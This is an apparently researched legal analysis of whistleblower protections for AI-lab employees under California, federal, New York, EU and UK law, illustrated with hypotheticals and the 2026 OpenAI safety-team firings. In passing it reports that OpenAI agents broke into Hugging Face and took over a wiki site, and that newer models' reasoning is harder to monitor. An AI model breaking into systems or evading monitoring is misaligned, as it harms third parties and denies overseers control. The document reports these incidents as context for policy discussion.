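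The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. In 2008 a federal appeals court applied it to the case of Teresa Chambers, a police chief who had warned that staff shortages endangered the public. The court told judges to consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. Danger that depends on speculative or improbable conditions doesn't qualify. Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have not required a catastrophe.

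Ines, the tester in the waterworks example, would have a good argument under this test. The release date is close, the model complies with little prompting, and contaminated water could hurt a lot of people. She wouldn't need to predict more than 50 casualties, as she would under SB 53. A researcher who fears that some model ten years from now will escape human control would have a much weaker case, even if she turned out to be right. The standard works best for a particular finding about a particular system, but some people speak out about AI because of more general or distant risks.

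The bill separately protects reports of security lapses that "could potentially" allow someone to steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. Priya, the security engineer who guards model weights, could report a badly protected server before anyone broke into it. She would need only a reasonable belief, as she would when reporting an AI violation.

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. They would not have to work on safety, and the developer could be any size. This would solve Marcus's problem if the developer paid him directly. If a staffing firm paid him, he might still have trouble, because the bill defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work. He could bring a claim against the firm, but the developer could argue that it had never been his employer. The definition would exclude unpaid outside testers.

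The permitted recipients include regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, members of Congress and people inside the company with authority to act. Journalists and outside safety groups are not on the list.

An employee who wins would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. If Priya earned $400,000 a year and spent 18 months without work, her back pay would be $600,000, which the bill would double to $1.2 million. That might not include the equity she would have earned, which at a fast-growing developer could be worth far more than her salary. She could seek the lost equity as compensatory damages, but would have to prove the loss.

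She would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court, with a jury, if the department hadn't reached a final decision in 180 days. For court cases, the bill sets a time limit of six years from the retaliation, or three from when she learned the important facts, with a maximum of ten. But she may have only 90 days to file the Labor Department complaint, because the bill borrows the procedure for it from a whistleblower law for airline workers. A court might decide that Congress meant to allow more time, but a lawyer would file within 90 days anyway.

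Employees could not waive these rights by contract, and employers could not force them into arbitration before they sought relief. OpenAI's arbitration form for job applicants would therefore not keep a retaliation claim out of court, and a release like the one in its 2024 exit papers probably would not either.

### The defence amendment and the House draft

The Senate bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the day it was introduced. Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a legislative tracking page, lists no later action.

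In June 2026, Grassley and Coons also filed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also say the amendment added contractors, but the original bill already covers them. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June shows that the amendment, number 6115, was one of well over 200 listed that day, and that the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table". This meant senators had not rejected it and could take it up later.

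The same month, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft. Section 113 of *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) copies much of Grassley's wording, including the permitted recipients, the Labor Department procedure and the time limits for going to court. Unlike Grassley's bill, the draft doesn't list security vulnerabilities as a separate subject for protected reports, but it adds disclosures protected by the federal employees' statute, including those about substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. That might let an employee report a danger without showing that her company had failed to respond. But Congress wrote that statute for civil servants, and a developer would surely dispute how it applies to a private laboratory.

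In July the sponsors introduced one part of the draft as a bill, the FRONTIER Act (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Their announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), lists audits, incident reports and a single national standard but doesn't mention whistleblowers. The bill went to House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

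In September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might not act quickly. As of early December 2026, none of these proposals appears to have become law, and bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Congress often finishes the defence bill in December, so a lawyer advising a client this month should read its final text before assuming that federal law hasn't changed.

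### Gaps and objections

Most whistleblower advocates support Grassley's bill, and their criticisms are mostly about details. The National Whistleblower Center backs it because insiders may be the first to recognise that something has gone wrong. LawAI finds that it meets nearly all of the institute's recommendations.

The most important is the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a research group, recommends that Congress remove it because it is undefined. An employee might have to show that she reasonably believed both that the danger was substantial and that the company had handled it badly. A junior tester may know that the danger is substantial but have no way of knowing whether the company is handling it badly, since managers could be planning a fix she hasn't heard about.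 The wording could also discourage early reports. If Ines wrote to a regulator on the day she found the waterworks problem, her employer could say that it hadn't yet had time to respond.

AIWI and CARMA seem to be right that the bill should drop it. There is a case for keeping some version, since developers test models to find dangers, and a company that finds one and delays the release has done what everyone wants. But the bill only forbids retaliation, so it could protect the report without punishing the company for the danger. A regulator who hears about a problem the company is already fixing loses only a little time.

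The bill also has no equivalent of the SEC's awards. Double back pay helps someone who has lost a salary, but not someone who keeps her job and finds that nobody in the industry will promote her. The bill gives no agency the SEC's power to fine a company for a gag clause before anyone has tested it. Employees would have to rely on the ban on waivers, which many would never learn about because the bill doesn't require employers to tell them.

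Employers can fairly object to the bill's breadth. It defines AI to include almost any system that learns from data, though it excludes common products such as word processors. It covers any violation of federal law committed during the use of AI, which might include a hospital's billing fraud if the hospital used AI to prepare its invoices. Existing laws cover much of that, and Congress could narrow the definition without reducing protection for anyone at a frontier developer.

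Trade secrets are a more serious concern. An employee could take details of a model's weaknesses to any of 535 members of Congress, and not every office is equipped to store them safely. The bill protects only a "lawful act", so it probably wouldn't protect someone who broke into a colleague's account to get evidence, but it doesn't specify how much technical detail an employee may share. A secure office with trained staff would address much of this concern.

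The business groups that opposed SB 53's early drafts called "specific and substantial danger" subjective. That objection would be weaker against the federal phrase, which courts have been interpreting for decades.

### What overriding state laws would do to SB 53

Grassley's bill wouldn't displace state law, so an employee in California could use it alongside section 1102.5 and SB 53. The Great American AI Act draft would override some state laws in exchange for federal rules.

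In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

The draft would block for three years any state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. It would not block laws on how people use or deploy models. A document from Trahan's office says that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and lists whistleblower standards among the matters that belong at the federal level. Roll Call noted that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing a state law and overriding it.

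Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it is a general employment law, not specific to AI. It also protects reports of federal violations, so it could cover employees who report breaches of the new federal duties. It is less certain that SB 53's whistleblower chapter would survive. An employee could argue that it regulates how companies treat workers, not how they develop models. The company would cite the document from Trahan's office.

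If the chapter were no longer in force, some people would be better off under section 113 and others worse off. Marcus would gain protection as a contractor. Priya could probably report a danger that might kill 40 people, which is below SB 53's threshold. Dana's best evidence is the false statement on the company's website, which SB 53 forbids. The draft forbids false statements only if the developer makes them knowingly and in the report that accompanies a new or substantially modified model. Unless the claim about monitoring also appeared in that report, Dana would need to point to another law that the claim broke, such as the securities rules.

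Covered employees could also lose the anonymous internal channel, the monthly updates, the yearly notices and the express ban on contracts that block their reports. Adding Grassley's bill to the federal package wouldn't replace the first three.

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Supporters answer that one national standard is easier to follow than fifty. That argument is reasonable when applied to audits and incident reports, where different forms and deadlines cost money. It is weaker for rules against retaliation, since a company can comply with every state's rule by not punishing people who report dangers.

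Employees would fare worst under a federal law that overrode SB 53 and included no whistleblower section. That could happen if Congress took up the national standard by itself and left the rest of the draft for later. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate Senate bill in September that would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). They had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell how it would treat whistleblowers.

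A lawyer preparing a report under SB 53 can reduce this risk now by also identifying a violation of another state or federal law, if the facts support one. The client would then still have a claim if Congress removed the one under SB 53.

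## Protection in New York, the European Union and the United Kingdom

The law may protect a researcher in Dublin who gives a warning, but not a colleague in San Francisco who gives the same one. The large developers also employ researchers in New York, London, Paris and Zurich, so a lawyer needs to know where a client works and which law governs her contract before telling her what she can safely report.

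### The place of work and the contract

LawAI reads California's Labor Code, which contains the state's whistleblower rules, as covering only people whose employment contracts are governed by California law. Most contracts name a governing law, but that clause doesn't always determine which protections apply. Under EU rules, the clause can't take away mandatory protections of the country where the employee normally works. Britain's Employment Rights Act applies whatever law the contract names, if the job has a strong enough connection with Britain. California generally doesn't let an employer impose another state's law on someone who lives and works in California, unless the employee's own lawyer helped negotiate the term.

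Koivula and Koch write in a guide for the Future of Life Institute that EU protection can also cover someone who works outside the EU under an EU employment contract, regardless of their citizenship.

Suppose a company sends a researcher from San Francisco to London for two years on her Californian contract. She may have rights in both places, and those rights could change when she goes home. Her lawyer should note where she was working both when she made the report and when the company punished her, and will probably need a British lawyer's help.

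Zurich is outside the EU, and Switzerland has no general whistleblower statute for private companies. Its parliament rejected one in 2020. Swiss courts expect an employee to tell her employer first, then the authorities, and the press only as a last resort. If the company dismisses her abusively, she can get at most six months' pay and can't get her job back. Giving a Swiss business secret to a foreign authority can be a crime, so a researcher in Zurich should see a Swiss lawyer before she writes to the SEC or the European Commission.

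### New York's section 740

New York protects more people than California does, and it protects more kinds of reports. Section 740 of its Labor Law, as published on FindLaw, applies to employers of any size. It covers former employees, as well as independent contractors who are individuals with no employees of their own. Marcus, the self-employed red-teamer in an earlier hypothetical, would have a claim in New York but not in California.

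In New York, an employee may report something that she reasonably believes either is illegal or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Until January 2022, she had to show an actual violation of law that also created such a danger, so a company that cites older decisions may be relying on a test that no longer applies. Ines, who found that a model would help someone tamper with a waterworks, could report that result without identifying a violation of law.

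She may tell a supervisor or a public body, which includes regulators, police, courts and members of Congress. The section also protects her if she refuses to take part in the dangerous activity or if she warns that she will go to a public body. Her lawyer would keep any demand for money out of that warning, because combining the two could look like extortion.

In New York, an employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem before she goes to a public body. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that the supervisor would destroy evidence, or already knows and won't act. Other exceptions cover physical harm and the welfare of a minor. Ines's managers had read her report and kept the release date, so she has probably met the requirement. A tester who wrote to the state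 attorney general on the day of the result might not have met it.

If a company retaliates against a whistleblower, she has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. The court can reinstate her, award her lost pay and legal costs, fine the company up to $10,000, and add punitive damages if the company acted wilfully or maliciously. Retaliation includes harming a former employee's job prospects elsewhere. But the company has a defence if it acted for a reason other than her whistleblowing, and the judge may make her pay its legal fees if her claim had no basis in law or fact.

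The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law and the civil service law* (2025), a bill introduced in April 2025, would weaken that defence. The employee would need to show only that her report was a motivating factor. If the company proved it would have done the same anyway, she would lose the right to reinstatement and back pay but could still recover legal costs and some other sums. The bill would also add damages for emotional distress. It had not changed section 740 by January 2026, and unless it passes, it lapses with the legislative session at the end of 2026.

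### What the RAISE Act adds

New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, contains no whistleblower protection. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned large developers from retaliating against employees who disclosed AI risks, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for each employee, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. Accounts differ on when legislators removed the ban, though the timing makes no difference to a client today. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the removal to the March amendments, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law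 After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says it happened in an earlier round.

Cooley calls the omission a notable departure from California's SB 53. The two frontier laws do differ in this way, but New York employees do not have less protection overall. The final text from the New York State Senate does not change rights under existing law, so section 740 still applies. That section covers dangers far below SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties. New York staff do lack SB 53's procedures, such as the anonymous internal channel and the yearly notice.

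The RAISE Act also gives workers more to report. From January, developers will have much the same duties as under SB 53, but only 72 hours to report most critical safety incidents. Section 740 will protect an employee or contractor who reports a breach. The worker can't sue over the breach itself, because the act gives that power to the attorney general. As in California, members of the public may also report critical safety incidents, in New York to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

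Until January, an employee in New York might argue that a breach of California's SB 53 counts as a violation under section 740, since the section covers violations of any "state" statute without specifying New York. She would do better to rely on a danger to public health or safety if she can.

### The EU directive

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive (2019/1937) sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. An employee in Paris therefore sues under French law, and the details vary between countries. Every member state had passed such a law by July 2025, but Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 Commission report that found some of these laws deficient, including in their protection against retaliation.

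The directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work: employees, the self-employed, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees, job applicants, suppliers' staff and former workers. It also protects relatives and colleagues who might face retaliation over the report, and individuals who help to make it, but not support organisations that help.

The directive covers a narrower range of subjects. A report must concern a breach of EU law in a listed field, such as product safety, data protection or network security, or an attempt to defeat the purpose of those rules. The employee needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and within the directive's scope. But the directive doesn't require countries to protect someone who reports only that something is dangerous.

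France and Ireland went further than the directive. French law also protects reports of a threat or harm to the public interest, and Irish law also protects reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered. A lawyer in either country should look at the national statute first, because a client who has read only about the directive may wrongly think she is protected only if she reports a violation.

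An employee in the European Union may report inside the company, to a public authority, or to both at once. Unlike in New York, she doesn't have to give the company a chance to correct the problem before going to an authority. Organisations with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Authorities also have three months to give feedback, or six in complicated cases.

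The directive protects a researcher who goes public in only two situations. In the first, she has already reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting internally, and nobody took appropriate action in time. Article 15 requires this external report, although Koivula and Koch suggest that an unanswered internal one is enough. In the second, she has reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would be dangerous or pointless, for example because the authority is colluding with the company. Believing only that the regulator is slow doesn't meet this second standard.

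Once a whistleblower shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the court must presume that the report caused the harm. The company then has to prove that it had good reasons for what it did. If it dismissed her for poor performance two months after the report, it will want to produce critical reviews from before the report. She also cannot sign these rights away, so a release like the one OpenAI used in 2024 would not defeat her claim.

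### The AI Act and the AI Office's channel

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the directive to infringements of the act. Protection for reports of these infringements began on 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). The AI Whistleblower Initiative argued that these reports were already protected because the AI Act is a product safety law. That argument could still help someone whose company punished her before that date.

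The act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that a model's cybersecurity is inadequate.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act's rules (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026), so a complaint about an older model may not yet describe a breach. It is unclear whether the rules cover risks from models that a developer uses only internally. This is a serious gap for anyone not protected by a broader national law, because some of the most worrying recent incidents involved internal tests.

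The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened a whistleblowing channel in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a provider can write in any EU language and attach documents. They can report and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names, according to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Three designated staff receive the reports, and the office needs the whistleblower's consent to pass identifying details to others, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). The initiative rates the channel highly, though it advised on the design and says it can't verify how the protections work in practice.

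The AI Office also runs the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires a name and contact details. A nervous client could easily choose this form by mistake.

Under the directive, a report to an EU body counts as an external report, so an employee in Dublin can use the channel and keep her protection if the subject qualifies. Koivula and Koch still expect national authorities to be the safer route while countries adapt their laws. An employee in California can also use the channel, but she gets only confidentiality, not EU protection against retaliation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative says she might qualify for protection through the SEC if the company misled its shareholders, but she would have to report to the SEC separately. SB 53 lists no foreign authorities among its permitted recipients, so her lawyer would normally send the report to California's attorney general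 first.

The Commission doesn't appear to have published how many people have used the channel. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The incidents were already public, so a tip need not have prompted the questions. But an insider who knows how well the monitoring works would have information the office wants.

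### The United Kingdom

The EU directive doesn't apply in the UK. Workers in Britain rely on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which Parliament inserted into the Employment Rights Act 1996. It protects a worker who discloses information if she reasonably believes that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing. These include crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to "the health or safety of any individual". The danger doesn't have to be illegal or affect many people, so the law is better suited than California's to disclosures of alarming test results.

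The act covers danger that exists now or is likely to arise. In Kraus v Penna, a 2004 case about breaches of legal duties, an appeal tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. A researcher who puts the chance of a disaster at 5 per cent could lose on that reading. She would answer that exposing people to a 5 per cent chance of death already puts them in danger, even though they will probably survive. That seems the better reading for safety cases, but her lawyer would still advise her to describe what the model can do today rather than rest her report on a forecast.

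The act covers employees, agency workers and many contractors who do the work themselves. It generally excludes people who run their own business and have the developer as a client, a group that may include some specialist red-teamers.

Telling the employer is the simplest route. Outside the company, the worker can go to a "prescribed person", a body on an official list, if she reasonably believes that the matter falls within its field and that her information is substantially true. None of the traditional regulators was set up for frontier AI. The Health and Safety Executive, which handles dangers to the public from work activities, may be the closest match for a physical danger. The AI Security Institute tests models for the government but isn't a regulator, and a report to it may not count as a report to a prescribed person. The act can protect disclosures to the press, but only if they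 are reasonable and meet further conditions, which usually include an earlier report to the employer or a prescribed person.

In the United Kingdom, a contract can't stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. If her employer dismisses her mainly for making one, the dismissal is automatically unfair from her first day in the job, and compensation has no upper limit. She can also ask a tribunal to keep her pay going until the hearing, but has only seven days to apply. The ordinary deadline for a claim has long been three months. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for six, but careful lawyers will work to three until they have confirmed that the longer limit covers their client.

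Members of both houses of the UK Parliament have proposed an Office of the Whistleblower, which would set standards and support people who report wrongdoing. None of these bills appears to have become law, and bills of this kind rarely pass without the government's backing. The office could give AI workers somewhere to go when no regulator covers their concern.

### One report in four places

Suppose Noor writes internal software for a large frontier developer. She finds that a new model with access to a hospital's equipment has been running without monitoring for three weeks. She reasonably believes that the model is likely to endanger patients and could kill about ten. The company never promised to monitor it, and she knows of no law that the company has broken. She tells her manager, who does nothing, and she wants to tell an authority.

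| Where Noor works | Does the law protect a report of the danger alone? | If she were self-employed | If she told a newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No. Ten deaths are too few for SB 53, and she doesn't work on safety | No | No |
| New York | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, unless she employs others | No |
| Ireland | Yes, if she chooses a suitable authority | Yes | Only under narrow conditions |
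| United Kingdom | Probably, if she chooses a suitable authority | Sometimes | Only under narrow conditions |

In an EU country that had done no more than the directive requires, she would need to point to a breach of the AI Act or another EU law, and the company could reply that it used the model only internally.

If the developer's published framework had promised constant monitoring, Noor could report the broken promise in California, as Dana could in the earlier example.

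A colleague in the New York office who knew the same facts could report the danger even without such a promise. That colleague would need separate advice, and Noor would still be at risk in San Francisco if the company guessed she was the source.

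## Who may be told: managers, agencies, Congress, outside safety groups and the press

An employee in San Francisco could send the same warning to her manager, the state attorney general, a member of Congress, a safety nonprofit and a reporter. If she reasonably believes it shows a violation of law, California protects her for telling the manager or the attorney general, but not for telling the nonprofit or the reporter. Her protection for telling the member of Congress is somewhere in between. This became a public argument in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers it suspected of sharing confidential information with an outside safety researcher.

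### Managers and colleagues

Most employees tell a manager first. Section 1102.5 and SB 53 both protect such a report if its subject qualifies. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that section 1102.5 protects a report even when the recipient already knows about the violation. In that case, a bartender had complained to a nightclub's owner that he hadn't paid her, and a lower court thought this wasn't a disclosure because he already knew. The ruling helps AI employees, whose managers have often seen an alarming test result before anyone complains about it.

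Only colleagues with authority to deal with the problem count as recipients, so an employee who has posted a warning in a company-wide chat channel should also write to a manager by name.

A protected report can still achieve nothing. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to The New York Times. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which twenty House Democrats repeated this account. Section 1102.5 probably protected the two employees if they pointed to a departure from OpenAI's published safety framework, but not if they only thought the monitoring was poor.

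### Agencies with an open investigation

Reporting to an agency is easier when it is already investigating the company, because the employee has less need to work out which law may have been broken and less reason to fear that nobody will read her letter. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that by early October 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had subpoenaed OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was investigating AI safety at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Bonta sued OpenAI in November. Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

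Section 1102.5 separately protects giving information to a public body that is conducting an investigation, which makes it harder for the company to argue that the employee chose the wrong recipient. She can also more easily show reasonable cause to believe there was a violation. For example, if she knows that a safety claim on OpenAI's website was false, the state has already explained in its complaint why such a claim might be illegal. The FTC Act bans deceptive practices but contains no rule against retaliation, so an employee in California who went to the FTC would rely on section 1102.5.

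An employee can tell investigators that a memo exists, who wrote it and roughly when, and let them subpoena it from the company. This is much safer for her than copying it.

An employee who has evidence of a federal crime may want to go to the FBI. A federal statute makes it a crime to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence, and retaliation includes interfering with the person's job. The statute may make a company's lawyers more cautious, but prosecutors seldom use it, and it won't get a fired employee her job back.

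Investigators do not represent the employee who talks to them, and they may settle the case without using anything she told them. California's evidence law lets the state refuse to reveal who reported a violation in confidence, but the privilege belongs to the state, which could waive it. Now that Attorney General Bonta has sued OpenAI, his lawyers must follow professional rules about contacting the other side's staff. An OpenAI employee should therefore have her own lawyer contact his office.

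An attorney general's investigation of an AI developer doesn't widen the range of subjects a tester there may report. If she finds something that breaks no law and falls below SB 53's threshold, the investigation gives her no additional protection for reporting it.

### Congress

Members of Congress have asked for the kind of information that only insiders have. On 10 August 2026, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent security lapses. Both companies replied, but Casar complained in a September statement, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, that neither had been open enough. An employee who knew what her company had left out might well have considered calling his office.

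She would have had less protection than she might have expected. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers reports to any member or committee of Congress, but only about fraud and only at listed companies and their contractors. Section 1102.5 protects testimony before a public body holding a hearing or inquiry, a description that fits a congressional committee well but is a weaker fit for a single member's office, even if the member has written a letter about the issue. SB 53 lets covered employees report to a "federal authority" without defining the term, and a developer could argue that it means only an agency.

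An older federal law may help more. It protects employees of federal contractors who tell a member of Congress about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Several AI developers sell to the government, and their employees could use this law to report a danger too small for SB 53. They would have three years to complain to the agency's inspector general about retaliation. But the company might argue that the danger was unrelated to its government work, or that its deal isn't a contract in the ordinary sense, because the Pentagon has bought some AI through more flexible agreements. Before relying on this law, a lawyer should find out what the developer has sold, to which agency and on what terms.

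The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say there, so a member could read a trade secret aloud on the House floor and the company could not sue the member for it. The employee would not share that immunity. A careful lawyer would send the report to the attorney general first, then offer committee staff a version without technical details.

### The OpenAI firings

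OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni around 1 October 2026. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

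On 1 September, The Information described a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that was said to improve performance while making the model's reasoning harder for people to see. The article led OpenAI to suspect a leak and look for the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. That month, the company's security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

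OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Constantin reports that OpenAI found their chats with him were set to delete messages after a fixed time. An employer may see this setting as concealment, but many people use it for privacy, and the missing messages can't show whether anyone sent a secret. OpenAI had some reason to be nervous about security, because the authorities had arrested one of its engineers weeks earlier on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room.

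OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. ABC News reported that the company called this a significant breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not give details or connect the firings to METR. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

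The researchers say the company gave them different reasons. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department never removed it after she asked. She says she opened one email by accident and reported it within minutes.

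On 8 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three published a four-page letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory bodies. They denied leaking to The Information and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and to honour its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. They also said they feared that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to limit METR's access.

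OpenAI and the researchers may both be sincere about whether anyone leaked, because they may define confidential information differently. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI may define the term much more broadly. Its 2024 exit papers defined proprietary information to include policies, practices and staffing. If the three had signed something similar, sharing a document could have broken the rules even with every technical secret removed. The two sides would still disagree about whether OpenAI would have fired people who did the same thing but had caused less trouble over safety.

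No California or federal whistleblower statute lists a private safety group as a recipient of disclosures. Even if Korbak and Balesni are right about everything, and OpenAI fired them for talking to METR and other safety groups, the company could give that reason without admitting to retaliation under these statutes. The statutes also don't protect someone whom a company wrongly suspects of leaking to a journalist, although section 1102.5 does protect someone wrongly suspected of tipping off the government.

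The researchers' better legal argument would be based on what they said inside the company. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) says they fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. If they told managers that reduced monitoring broke OpenAI's safety framework or created a catastrophic danger, those reports could have been protected disclosures. They could also argue that OpenAI feared they would go to the government next. A general campaign for more openness would be harder to fit into either statute.

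On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about the firings, calling the three "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to promise not to fire people who share safety information and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. They wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside groups. They noted that OpenAI's reply of 31 August had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring. They also asked the company to keep its pause on training and testing its most capable models until it had independent oversight.

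OpenAI had no legal duty to answer the letter from twenty members of Congress, because it was not a subpoena. The promise they requested would go further than the law, since "safety information" could include a danger that breaks no rule, and an employee could share it with anyone. As with the "Right to Warn" principles, an employee would want that promise in her contract.

### Should the law protect telling an outside evaluator?

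Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, wrote soon after the firings that he had no firm opinion on them because he didn't know what the researchers had shared or with whom. In a post quoted by Nolan, he said that California generally protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups. He thought there "probably shouldn't be" one, but added that this didn't make the firings right.

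He seems to be correct about the statutes. The case for leaving them that way is also fairly strong. "AI safety group" isn't a legal category, and anyone can found such a group. A private group may have no duty to keep what it hears secret, and its staff may later work for a rival developer. A company can lose a trade secret altogether if it shares it with someone who has no duty to keep it confidential. The attorney general can also issue a subpoena or sue, which METR can't do.

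Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, compare the firings with OpenAI leaders' public support for outside evaluation. They draw on experience working inside a frontier lab and helping whistleblowers. In September Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. About two weeks later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that committed developers to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Two days later, OpenAI fired the researchers, including its contact for one of the independent evaluators.

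Turner, Scorah and Koch argue that a company that polices itself shares what it wants and hides the rest. They point out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI also kept quiet about agents that had taken over a German wiki site until outside researchers found out. They say OpenAI stayed silent for weeks, while Nolan reports that it had known for months. They add that OpenAI's chief scientist said he wanted to prevent a race towards models nobody can monitor, and that two days later the company released a model it describes in its own documents as harder to monitor.

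This is good evidence that outsiders need a way to learn what companies don't volunteer, but weaker evidence that they should learn it from any employee who decides to tell them. An employee can already report a company's broken promise to the state attorney general, though that office might not understand what it receives. An evaluator at METR can see what is wrong in a record of a model's reasoning, while a consumer-protection lawyer may need weeks and an expert to do the same.

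Bullock's position is much more convincing when the employee chooses the group than when the company does. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research in for six days after the Hugging Face break-in, and critics said METR got too little time and access. A developer that brings in an evaluator can tell regulators and customers that an independent body has looked at its work, but that assurance is worth little if staff think they could lose their jobs for answering frankly.

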